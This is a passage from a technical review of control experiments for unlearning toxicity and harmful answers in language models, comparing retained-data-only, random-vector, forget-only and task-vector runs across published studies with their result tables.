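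The two pieces of advice are compatible because one concerns format and the other content. For toxicity, matching the format seems safer. Overlap in topic should do less harm than it does with facts, because a courteous reply about football doesn't reteach insults about football, whereas a biology paper can reteach a dangerous fact from a similar paper. A direct comparison on toxicity would be better evidence than this argument.

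### Training on a model's own greedy text

Training on greedy continuations sharpens the model's predictions, which is easy to mistake for detoxification. Suppose the starting model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 at some position. Greedy decoding always picks the first, so the retained text always contains it there. Training then moves probability from the other two tokens to the first, because cross-entropy keeps falling until the first token's probability reaches 1.

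Text that the model samples at random from its own probabilities would not do this. Each token would then appear as the target in proportion to p, and the average gradient would be

$$-\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla\log q(v),$$

the same sum that came to zero for the KL anchor. Apart from sampling noise, the model would stay where it was.

Sharpening can lower a toxicity score by making the model more predictable, without making it rank less toxic continuations higher. If one in twenty continuations of a prompt is toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 tries is 72%. If sharpening halves the rate to one in forty, that chance falls to 47%, even though the most likely continuation is the same as before.

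This effect is a deduction from the loss function, not a reported finding. The deduction assumes that the greedy text came from the model being trained or a very similar one. The effect would also make human writing harder to predict, which fits the rise in WikiText perplexity in the control by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, but other kinds of damage would produce the same rise.

There are two ways to check this. The first is to measure the entropy of the next-token probabilities before and after training. Entropy indicates how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens, so a large fall points to sharpening. The second is to train on random samples from the starting model instead of the greedy text, after discarding those with high toxicity scores. On average, only the discarding would then change the model, so any fall in toxicity beyond sampling noise would come from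 selecting polite text.

### Keeping the perplexity test separate

Held-out perplexity is much less sensitive to damage if the held-out text comes from the same corpus as the retained data, because training on the retained data helps preserve the model's performance on that kind of text.

The clearest risk is training and evaluating the model on the same passages. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) uses the test split of WikiText-2 as its retained data. This does no obvious harm to multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, but measuring perplexity on that split later would test the model on its own training text. Switching to the larger WikiText-103 wouldn't help, since the two collections share their test articles. *PPL-Factory* (2026), which is about data selection rather than unlearning, avoids the problem by fine-tuning only on the training split and keeping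 the validation and test splits for perplexity.

Training and test text can share a domain even when they come from separate splits. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues describe WikiText-2 as excluded from unlearning, but their prompts come from WikiText sentences, and their KL anchor covers the prompts as well as the continuations. Even if no test sentence appears among the prompts, the anchor directly preserves the model's predictions on Wikipedia prose, so a good perplexity score on WikiText-2 is weak evidence about its predictions on dialogue, news or code. The shared domain also favours runs with a retained-data term over the forget-only run, which has nothing to preserve those predictions.

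Ji and colleagues avoided both problems in their Harry Potter experiment by retaining 400 paragraphs of C4, a large collection of web pages, and measuring perplexity on WikiText. Atil and colleagues retained WikiText but tested general ability on MMLU.

### Build checklist

1. Find the full method's retained-data term. If it is an anchor, enter the starting model's toxicity as T_R, and label any cross-entropy run as a separate control.
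2. For an anchored method, run the anchor alone for a few dozen steps with dropout and weight decay off, and confirm that the weights stay put.
3. If the budget allows, add a full-method run with cross-entropy in place of the anchor.
4. Use the full method's retained text, and compute the loss on the same tokens.
5. Match the format of the forget set, and score the retained text for toxicity before training.
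6. Record who or what wrote the text. If a model did, record which one and whether it decoded greedily or sampled.
7. Take the perplexity test from a different corpus, and check that no toxicity test prompt appears in the retained text.
8. Report the loss, the direction of any KL term, the source and amount of text, and the dropout and weight decay settings.

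## What retained-data-only runs have shown

The effect of training on ordinary text alone varies widely across published controls. In language models with no safety training, it has produced between a twentieth and three-quarters of the improvement that unlearning achieved. In safety-trained models, it has often made behaviour worse. Few of these controls match the full unlearning method exactly, and several studies measured harmful answers instead of toxic language.

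### The control for REPO

The closest published control for toxic language is the cross-entropy run on GPT-2 small by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues. They compared it with REPO and with a SURE-style objective, SURE being an earlier unlearning method for image classifiers. They used Perspective API to score the toxicity of each model's continuations on their own paired dataset and on 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

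| GPT-2 small | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, paired dataset | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.512 | 0.282 | 28.0 |
| Cross-entropy on retained data | 0.445 | 0.237 | 45.8 |
| SURE-style objective | 0.375 | 0.202 | 34.0 |
| REPO | 0.191 | 0.102 | 28.2 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, the control lowered the average score by 0.067 and REPO lowered it by 0.321, so the control's ordinary training achieved 21% of REPO's reduction. On the paired dataset, it achieved 25%. The researchers also report an average score of 0.21 for REPO on RealToxicityPrompts elsewhere in the paper, which would raise the 21% share to 22%.

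The share of the gain that a retained-data-only control achieves also depends on how strong the target objective is. REPO trains a small network, the discriminator, to tell toxic from non-toxic text by the language model's activations, and trains the language model to make that harder. With a simpler discriminator, toxicity fell only to 0.240. Compared with that result, the same control would have achieved a quarter of the gain.

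These percentages compare two ways of using the same text. REPO's own retained-data term is a KL anchor, so an exact control has a $T_R$ of 0.512, and the target objective accounts for the entire drop of 0.321.

The paper contains two different perplexity figures for the control. In the text, perplexity rises from 28 to 34, but the table lists 45.8 for the control and 34.0 for the SURE-style objective. The table is more likely to be right, since the figure in the text matches the neighbouring row. ICML lists the paper as *REPO*, with a revised abstract that has no perplexity figure.

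If so, the control raised perplexity by 63%, more than any other run in the comparison, and damage to the model may explain some of the small drop in toxicity. The model did not collapse, though, since a score for the overlap between its continuations and the real ones fell only from 0.193 to 0.186. A lower learning rate might have done less harm, but its effect on toxicity is unknown. The control was run only on the smallest of the paper's three models.

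Another experiment by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues gives indirect evidence about the retained text. They took models that had already gone through unlearning, trained them for three more epochs on retained examples (1,000 according to the main text, 100 according to the appendix) and checked whether toxicity returned. They tested five unlearning methods on GPT-2 medium and Gemma-2B, with two toxicity tests for each. Toxicity rose in 16 of the 20 comparisons and fell in four, mostly by tiny amounts. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.018 to a rise of 0.060.

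If training on the retained text strongly reduced toxicity, further training on it should have lowered toxicity, at least in the models that were still fairly toxic. The procedure was strong enough to change a model, since training on just ten toxic examples at the same learning rate raised one method's score from 0.332 to 0.678. But the results don't include a starting model trained on the same retained examples, so they can't give a value for $T_R$.

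### Harmful answers from OPT and Llama 2

Two older studies ran controls for unlearning harmful answers, using question-and-answer pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF as the forget set. Yao and colleagues trained their control on books, while Liu, Dou and colleagues trained theirs on safe answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer. The last column is the control's drop in that percentage divided by the unlearning method's drop.

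| Study and model | Before training | Control | Unlearning | Control's drop as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, OPT-1.3B | 47% | 34.5% | 1% | 27% |
| Yao and colleagues, OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 15% | 1.5% | 74% |
| Yao and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 54% | 51% | 2% | 6% |
| Liu, Dou and colleagues, OPT-2.7B | 54% | 18.5% | 3% | 70% |
| Liu, Dou and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 57% | 52% | 3% | 9% |
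| Liu, Dou and colleagues, Llama 2 13B | 55.5% | 53% | 3% | 5% |

Neither control matches its full method, so the last column only compares rival treatments. Some of the drops are also too small to interpret. Yao and colleagues used 200 prompts per set, and Llama 2 improved by three points on prompts from the forget set but got worse by one point on unseen prompts.

The unlearning figures for Yao and colleagues come from a run they label "GA", for gradient ascent. Their full loss has three terms: gradient ascent on the harmful answers, a mismatch term that trains the model to answer harmful prompts with random, unrelated responses, and a KL anchor on TruthfulQA. The "GA" run drops only the mismatch term, so it keeps the KL anchor and is not a forget-only run, despite its label.

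The results are consistent with the "GA" run being the full method rather than gradient ascent alone. Applying gradient ascent directly for about 1,000 batches made the model answer normal questions with nonsense. In the "GA" run, OPT-1.3B's answers to normal questions scored −3.84 from a model that rates answer quality, close to the −3.60 they scored before unlearning. In the four-run table, this study's "GA" figures therefore belong under the full method, $T_{FR}$, and $T_F$ should be left empty.

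The version with the mismatch term ended with harmful rates of 6%, 3% and 1% on the three models. The term creates another problem for attributing these results to gradient ascent, because it is itself cross-entropy on ordinary text. Without gradient ascent, this version would still train the model to answer harmful questions with something irrelevant, which could lower the harmful rate considerably. Yao and colleagues' comparison does not include a run with the mismatch term but without gradient ascent.

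Output quality makes both sides of the comparison harder to interpret. After unlearning with GA, the models mostly answered harmful prompts with blanks or meaningless strings. Yao and colleagues accept this outcome, but it means their unlearning figures measure how thoroughly GA stopped the models from answering those prompts meaningfully.

The book-trained OPT controls also lost quality. The percentage of unique tokens in their answers to harmful prompts fell from 79% to 58% for OPT-1.3B and from 82% to 57% for OPT-2.7B, so the text became more repetitive. Their quality score on normal questions dropped from about −3.6 to −5.3 and −5.4. Llama 2 showed neither decline, and its rate of harmful answers barely changed. The loss of quality may therefore explain part of the OPT models' improvement. Training on books may also have led them to continue a question as if it were a story, which would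 avoid a harmful answer without making the model safer.

Damage to the model is a less convincing explanation for the control's result in Liu, Dou and colleagues' study. Training on safe answers cut OPT-2.7B's harmful rate by 35.5 points, while the perplexity of its answers to normal prompts improved from 31.5 to 24.0. The same training hardly helped Llama 2 7B. Between 200 and 1,000 steps, that model's harmful rate fell only from 57% to 53%, compared with a fall from 44% to 3% under the full method.

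Either kind of text improved OPT-2.7B greatly but Llama 2 only a little. This suggests that the model, or its training settings, mattered more than whether the text was books or safe answers. One study used GPT-4 as the judge and the other used a moderation model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so their agreement is unlikely to be a quirk of one judge.

An unlearning method can beat its control on one model and do worse than it on another. Liu, Dou and colleagues tested a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. On OPT-2.7B, this left a harmful rate of 29.5%, worse than the control's 18.5%. On Llama 2 7B, it left 35%, better than the control's 52%.

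### Non-toxic text as a method in its own right

Some researchers have used training on non-toxic text as the only treatment, with no target objective. This applies domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which continues a model's ordinary training on text from a chosen domain. Gehman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with non-toxic web documents.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) compared DAPT with their own unlearning method, Quark, on GPT-2 Large. Quark samples continuations from the model, sorts them into five groups by toxicity score and puts a different marker token in front of each group. It then trains the model on all five groups with a cross-entropy loss and a KL penalty, and repeats the cycle. At test time, it puts the marker for the least toxic group in front of every prompt.

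The table shows the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 tries, first on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and then on creative writing prompts. The researchers trained PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the same toxicity scores.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic chance, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic chance, creative writing | Output perplexity, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
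| Starting model | 0.520 | 0.610 | 11.3 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.363 | 31.2 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.048 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.018 | 12.5 |

DAPT achieved 33% of Quark's gain on RealToxicityPrompts and 42% on the creative writing prompts. Quark's lead over DAPT was still slightly larger on the creative writing prompts, at 0.345 compared with 0.325.

DAPT is a weak control for Quark. Lu and colleagues took DAPT's scores from an earlier study instead of running it, and the two methods learned from different text. Quark trained on the model's own continuations of 85,000 prompts from the same collection as the main test. It also learned from Perspective's scores, and Perspective then scored the results, so some of Quark's advantage may be specific to that classifier.

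Human raters saw a much smaller difference when Lu and colleagues asked them to compare pairs of texts. On RealToxicityPrompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than DAPT's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. They judged it less toxic than the starting model's text in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. On creative writing, they judged Quark's text less toxic than DAPT's in 16% of comparisons and more toxic in 10%.

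DAPT may still have been worse than Quark despite the tie. Comparing single texts is less sensitive than measuring the probability that at least one of 25 is toxic, because most individual continuations of harmless prompts are not toxic under any model. Still, the test found a difference between Quark and the starting model but not between Quark and DAPT, so the automatic scores may exaggerate what Quark added.

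The more recent *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested training on text alone. The researchers had a language model rewrite each passage in a collection of hate speech to remove the toxicity while keeping as much of the meaning as possible. They then fine-tuned four other models on the rewritten passages. The test prompts came from ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, and the table again shows the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25.

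| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Distinct word pairs before | Distinct word pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Toxicity fell by 67% to 80% without any loss term that pushed the models away from toxic text. Shao and colleagues' abstract gives the drop for GPT2-XL as 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best competing methods. Toxicity also fell for statements about disability, a subject they had left out of the training data. For GPT2-XL, the chance of a toxic continuation of these statements fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

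The retained text had unusual advantages here. It discussed the same kinds of social groups as the test prompts, and the Detoxify classifier both helped select the rewrites and scored the final models. Also, as the rewriting model chose each word, the software compared its probabilities with those of a small model trained on the hate speech, and lowered the scores of the words that the toxic model favoured most. The retained text therefore carries some of the information that a target objective would use, even though the loss doesn't contain one.

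The text also became less varied, with the length-adjusted count of distinct word pairs falling by roughly 40% to 50%. Part of the reported improvement could therefore come from the sharpening effect described for greedily decoded text.

### When ordinary text makes a model worse

Unlike the earlier examples, which began with pretrained models that had no safety training, Sasaki and colleagues began with instruction-tuned models already trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. Their retained-data-only run used medical instructions and answers, with the same cross-entropy loss as the full method, which is a closer match than in most studies.

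The retained-data-only runs were tested for harmful compliance rather than toxic language. A separate language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. A courteous explanation of how to build a weapon would be judged unsafe but still get a low toxicity score. The prompts combined 100 harmful questions with 20 jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | Before training | Medical text only | Standard unlearning | Exclusive Unlearning |
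|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 52.5% | 48.6% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.1% | 60.3% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | 14.2% | 39.2% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 29.2% | 45.9% | 42.1% | 0.3% |

"Standard unlearning" combines gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples with training on the medical text. Exclusive Unlearning, the researchers' own method, aims to make the model forget almost everything except medicine. It samples text from the model and pushes the model's predictions on that text towards random guessing, while also training on the medical text.

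For Llama-3.2-3B, the choice of baseline reverses the verdict on standard unlearning. The method left the model 7.4 points worse than it was at the start but 34.8 points better than the control. The two OLMo models show the same reversal. In the notation of the four-run table, the Llama model's figures are

$$T_0-T_R=18.1-60.3=-42.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_R-T_{FR}=60.3-25.5=34.8.$$

The target objective offset most of the harm done by the medical training. Giving the retained-data term's contribution as a percentage would be meaningless here, because −42.2 divided by the total change of −7.4 is 570%. Experimenters should report the two contributions in points whenever they have opposite signs.

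The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital that needs a medical model will fine-tune on medical text anyway, so it should compare unlearning with the control. A company deciding whether to alter a general chatbot that already works should compare unlearning with the starting model, because it could leave the chatbot alone.

The control's average accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose slightly for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.9% to 45.0%, so collapse does not explain its unsafe answers. Sasaki and colleagues applied their fixed-refusal rule to standard unlearning and to their own method, Exclusive Unlearning. The outputs the rule replaced were almost always gibberish, so the near-zero rates for Exclusive Unlearning show that the model had lost the ability to answer and that the refusals were added afterwards.

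Mathematical text produced even more varied results, so a single control on one model would have poorly predicted the others. After training on this text alone, Llama-3.2-1B gave unsafe answers to 61% of the plain harmful questions, up from 7%. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 2% to 0% on those questions, but its rate on the jailbreak prompts rose from 18.1% to 29.4%.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) found in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* that benign training can also increase toxic language. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models for one epoch on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. They had no target objective, so their experiment measures only $T_0 - T_R$. They tested the models on 2,400 prompts, mostly from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the outputs with a classifier trained to detect hate speech. They also tested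 the original pretrained models where developers had released them.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxic replies became more common in five of the six models, with no credible change in Llama-2-7B. Training on Dolly undid nearly all of the developers' reduction in toxicity in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and it made Gemma-2B more toxic than the original pretrained model. On the 1,000 prompts chosen for severe toxicity, Gemma-2B's rate of toxic replies rose from 1.5% to 14.6%.

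Hawkins and colleagues used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. When unlearning an instruction-tuned model, a retained-data term that uses cross-entropy on similar text will therefore probably work against the target objective, even with light training.

### Why the size and sign vary

Whether the rate rises or falls seems to depend largely on the starting model. The six models trained on Dolly started between 0.6% and 6.3% and ended in a narrower range, between 5.8% and 8.8%. Sasaki and colleagues' medical controls followed the same pattern more loosely on jailbreak prompts, starting between 14% and 53% and ending between 39% and 60%. In both experiments, the rate fell only for the model that started highest.

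One explanation is that ordinary training pulls a model towards a level of toxicity set by its pretraining and the new text. A safety-trained model starts below that level and becomes more toxic, while a raw pretrained model starts above it and becomes less toxic. Instruction data in which the assistant always complies may also increase harmful answers, because it doesn't train the model to refuse.

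The pattern comes from only ten models and does not fit every result. The controls trained on mathematics ended anywhere between 29% and 73% on the jailbreak prompts, and safe answers did little for the pretrained Llama 2 models, which had plenty of room to improve. Even so, the pattern is a good reason not to apply REPO's figure of a fifth to a chatbot, since Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues deliberately left out instruction-tuned models to test detoxification on raw ones.

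The content of the retained text affects the size of the drop in toxicity. The clearest evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who trained GPT2-XL on several rewrites of the same passages, using the same type of training each time. The chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.54 to only 0.48 when they produced the rewrites with a prompt alone, and to 0.26 when they also suppressed the words that the toxic model favoured.

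The model trained on prompt-only rewrites scored 0.30 for distinct word pairs and the other scored 0.28, so reduced variety can't account for the gap in toxicity between them. The two sets of rewrites were also about equally close in meaning to the originals. Removing more of the toxicity from the training text made the resulting model less toxic, so a "non-toxic" label on a dataset is too vague to predict how toxic a control trained on it will be.

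The effect may also depend on how much the text differs from what the model would have written anyway. The continuations in REPO's control came from greedy decoding, so if GPT-2 or a similar model wrote them, they contained little that was new to the model. That control reduced the average toxicity score by 13%. DAPT reduced the chance of a toxic continuation by 31% in GPT-2 Large, and the rewritten hate speech reduced it by 67% in GPT2-XL. These results are consistent with a larger effect from less familiar text, but the three studies used different model sizes, prompts and toxicity measures, and no one has compared the three kinds of text on a single model.

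## Testing the target objective with forget-only, random and substitute runs

A run on retained data alone shows what happens without the target objective, but not whether the toxic text in that objective matters. Disturbing the model in some other way might have lowered the score as much. To test this, experimenters drop the retained data or replace one part of the method with a random or harmless substitute.

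| Control | What changes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-only run | No retained data | The retained data produced the drop |
| Random vector | Direction of the weight change | Any weight change of that size lowers toxicity |
| Harmless forget set | Content of the forget set | Moving away from any similar text lowers toxicity |
| Random activation direction | Direction of the push inside the network | Disturbing the activations in any direction is enough |
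| Random choice of weights | Which weights training may edit | Editing fewer weights is enough, whichever they are |
| Different editing mechanism | How the objective alters the model | The objective alone determines the result |

### The task-vector study

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, ran several of these controls on GPT-2. Their method first makes the model more toxic and then reverses the change. They fine-tuned the model for five epochs on comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, using only those with toxicity scores above 0.8. In GPT-2 Large, this raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the starting weights from the fine-tuned weights gives a task vector, and the edited model moves the opposite way:

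$$\tau=\theta_{\text{toxic}}-\theta_{\text{start}},\qquad \theta_{\text{edited}}=\theta_{\text{start}}-\lambda\tau.$$

The researchers tried values of the scale λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest value that kept perplexity on WikiText-103 within 0.5 points of the starting model's.

For the random control, they replaced τ with random numbers of the same overall size. In their image experiments, where they give the procedure in full, they drew a vector r from a normal distribution for each layer and rescaled it to the length of that layer's task vector:

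$$\tau_{\text{random}}=r\,\frac{\|\tau\|}{\|r\|}.$$

They also ran gradient ascent on the toxic comments and ordinary fine-tuning on comments with toxicity scores below 0.2. Each model then generated 1,000 texts beginning with "I don't care if this is controversial", and the Detoxify classifier scored them.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity score | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
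| Starting model | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Negated toxic vector | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

The negated vector counts as a forget-only run because its training used no ordinary text. WikiText was used only to choose λ. Retained data therefore can't explain the fall from 4.8% to 0.8%, and perplexity rose too little to suggest that the model had collapsed.

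Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments achieved three points of the negated vector's four-point gain, a much larger share than the fifth to a quarter that REPO's control achieved. The remaining gap is ten texts in a thousand, small enough for sampling error to matter.

The negated vector's scale was also chosen to meet the perplexity limit, while the non-toxic run exceeded that limit by 0.3 points. Shrinking the non-toxic run's weight change to meet the same limit would have made the comparison fairer, but the run might then have reduced toxicity less.

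### How much a random vector can rule out

The random vector's effect on GPT-2 Large was too small to measure, but on the smallest model it was much closer to the negated vector's.

| Model | Toxic outputs: start | Random vector | Negated toxic vector | Perplexity: start | Random vector | Negated toxic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.9 |
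| GPT-2 Small | 3.7% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 25.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

On GPT-2 Small, the negated vector produced a gain of 1.2 points and the random vector a gain of 0.5 points. The two resulting models differed by seven toxic texts in a thousand, so this result alone is weak evidence that the toxic direction mattered. The evidence is stronger for the two larger models, where the random vector produced 4% of the negated vector's gain in one and none in the other.

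Even there, the control answers a narrow question. To a first approximation, a change v in the weights alters any smooth measure of behaviour by

$$g\cdot v=\|g\|\,\|v\|\cos\angle(g,v),$$

where g is the gradient of that measure. In a space of 100 million dimensions, roughly the number of weights in GPT-2 Small, a random vector's cosine with any fixed direction is typically about one ten-thousandth. A random vector of ordinary length therefore does very little to toxicity, perplexity or anything else.

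The GPT-2 Large result shows that not every weight change of that size lowers toxicity. But the random vector left perplexity at 16.4, while the negated one raised it to 16.9, so the control doesn't show what an equally damaging random change would do. An experimenter can test this by enlarging the random vector until perplexity also reaches 16.9, preferably with several random draws.

Ilharco and colleagues made a better-matched comparison using images. They tried to make CLIP, a model that matches images with text, forget how to classify eight kinds of images, and used its accuracy on a ninth set, ImageNet, to measure damage. For the largest model, both the negated and random vectors reduced ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. Accuracy on the images to be forgotten fell from 64.8% to 19.0% with the negated vectors but only to 60.9% with the random ones. Since the damage was equal, the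 direction of the vectors clearly mattered. The toxicity experiment also needs a comparison of negated and random vectors that cause equal damage.

### Why gradient ascent collapses

Gradient ascent is also a forget-only run, but its perplexity of over 10¹⁰ makes its 0.0% toxicity uninformative. Guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 50,257, so the trained model must have confidently predicted the wrong tokens.

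Gradient ascent has no minimum to converge to, because its loss keeps falling as q, the probability of the actual next token in a toxic text, approaches zero.

Ordinary training raises a token's logit and gradient ascent lowers it, both with a gradient of size 1 − q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the token. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the model improves, from 0.7 when q is 0.3 to 0.01 when q is 0.99. In gradient ascent, it grows as the token becomes less likely, reaching 0.999 when q is 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore keeps changing weights that the model also uses for ordinary text, even after the toxic text has become improbable.

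NPO's push fades because it is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by

$$\frac{2\,r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}},\qquad r=\frac{p_{\text{edited}}}{p_{\text{starting}}}.$$

This factor starts at 1. With β at 0.1, it drops to about 0.013 once the text's log-probability has fallen by 50. The drop slows the collapse but doesn't guarantee that the model stays usable, as the Harry Potter results for NPO alone showed.

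The collapsed GPT-2 models also show how unreliable classifiers are on gibberish. After gradient ascent, GPT-2 Large's average toxicity score rose from 0.06 to 0.45, although none of its texts counted as toxic. If the cut-off was the usual 0.5, most of the texts must have scored just below it. The Medium and Small models, whose perplexity also exceeded 10¹⁰, averaged 0.00. A reader who saw only the average scores would conclude that gradient ascent had made the Large model over seven times as toxic and removed all toxicity from the other two.

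A collapsed gradient-ascent run may have moved the weights in a useful direction, but too far. In their image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues took weights partway between the starting model and the gradient-ascent model. This recovered much of the lost ImageNet accuracy and gave a better balance between forgetting and damage than negated task vectors did.

The same repair could help with toxicity, and it needs no further training. An experimenter can scale down the forget-only run's total weight change until its perplexity matches the full method's, then compare toxicity. The result belongs in a separate row because the scaled model differs from the full method in more than the missing retained-data term.

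### Separating toxicity from the rest of the vector

Fine-tuning on abusive comments teaches a model to write in the style of internet comments as well as to be toxic, and any fine-tuning may change some of the same general-purpose features. Negating the resulting task vector reverses all of these changes together.

In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues tried to subtract only the toxic part of a task vector. They made toxic vectors by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on toxic text and compared them with vectors from other fine-tuned versions of the model, including ones trained on physics problems and on questions about the Roman Empire.

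For each weight matrix W in a task vector, they computed a projection P, which keeps the output directions that W can change and removes the rest. If two task vectors can both change a direction z, then

$$P_1P_2\,z=z,$$

so z is an eigenvector of the product with eigenvalue 1. A direction that only one of them can change has an eigenvalue near zero. Real vectors rarely line up perfectly, so the researchers treated every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.85 as shared. They removed the shared directions from the toxic vector and negated what remained:

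$$W_{\text{unique}}=W-P_{\text{shared}}W.$$

| LLaMA-2-7B | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole toxic vector negated | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part negated | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 or 34.7 |

The ability score averages four tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and multilingual question answering. It has two values in the last row because the researchers made a separate toxic vector from each toxicity dataset. The abstract describes the ToxiGen result as a 47% reduction, but the drop from 79.1 to 32.1 is 47 points, or 59%.

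Removing the shared part lowered toxicity further, with less loss of ability. Damirchi and colleagues explain that the shared part had prevented them from subtracting more of the vector without harming the model. If the shared part had been responsible for the lower toxicity, removing it should have weakened the effect, so the result is good evidence that the useful part of the edit was specific to the toxic vector, or at least absent from the vectors in the comparison pool.

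The choice of pool affects what the method treats as specific. The model kept the most ability when the pool contained every available vector and the least when it contained only two, from the original LLaMA-2 chat model and an uncensored version. The full pool includes uncensored models, which may share some directions with toxic text, so the method could discard part of what it is meant to isolate. A more direct control would subtract only the shared part, at a scale that did equal damage. The toxicity comparison includes neither this run nor one that subtracts a physics vector.

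### Changing the forget set

Another way to test the toxic content is to keep the training procedure and change only the text in the forget set. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) compared toxic text from an existing dataset with toxic text that the model wrote itself. They searched for instructions that made LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produce varied and highly toxic continuations, trained a small add-on module on those continuations, and subtracted the module's weights from the model.

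They adjusted the amount subtracted so that toxicity ended at a similar level for each forget set, then compared perplexity on WikiText-2. To measure toxicity, they took the highest score among 25 continuations of each challenging prompt and averaged those scores across prompts.

| Forget set | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.731 | 7.21 |
| Existing text from RealToxicityPrompts | 0.325 | 10.40 |
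| Model's own text, Civil Comments prompts | 0.338 | 9.62 |
| Model's own text, RealToxicityPrompts prompts | 0.342 | 7.81 |

Using the model's own text did much less damage for a similar drop in toxicity. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the text being closer to what the model had already learned. The explanation is plausible, since text written by people also differs from the model's output in vocabulary, subject and style, and subtracting the module removes some of these along with the toxicity.

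The toxicity scores may be less closely matched than they appear. Elsewhere, the paper lists an external-data run with almost the same perplexity, 10.41, but a toxicity score of 0.448. If both rows describe the same model and the higher score is correct, the external-data run did worse on both measures, which would strengthen the paper's conclusion.

The same experiment offers a rare look at the retained-data term working against the target objective. After the first subtraction, toxicity was 0.342. The researchers then trained a second module on retained data and added it at a weight of 0.3. Perplexity fell from 7.81 to 6.87, below the starting model's, but toxicity rose to 0.469, reversing a third of the earlier reduction. A second, smaller subtraction lowered toxicity to 0.305 and raised perplexity to 7.55. The invented four-run example showed the same pattern.

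Both kinds of forget set were toxic, so this comparison shows which kind of toxic text works better, not whether the text has to be toxic. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether the forget set has to contain the target material, but they used hazardous biology and the Harry Potter books. They damaged or rewrote the forget set, trained models on it, and tested them on the original material.

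Training with RMU on the original texts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.9% to 32.3%. Accuracy fell to 33.8% when a random 30% of the tokens were hidden, and to 31.4% when a language model had reworded every text. Random guessing on these four-option questions would give 25%. Hiding more than 30% of the tokens made forgetting noticeably weaker. Training on only the tokens that a language model judged most relevant to biosecurity worked about as well as training on the whole text.

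These results suggest that the effect depends on the subject matter of the forget set and little on its exact wording. The models unlearned with altered texts also got mostly the same questions wrong as the model unlearned with the originals, with an overlap of more than 93%. General damage would be unlikely to produce such a close match, although the training method shared by all the runs could have contributed to it.

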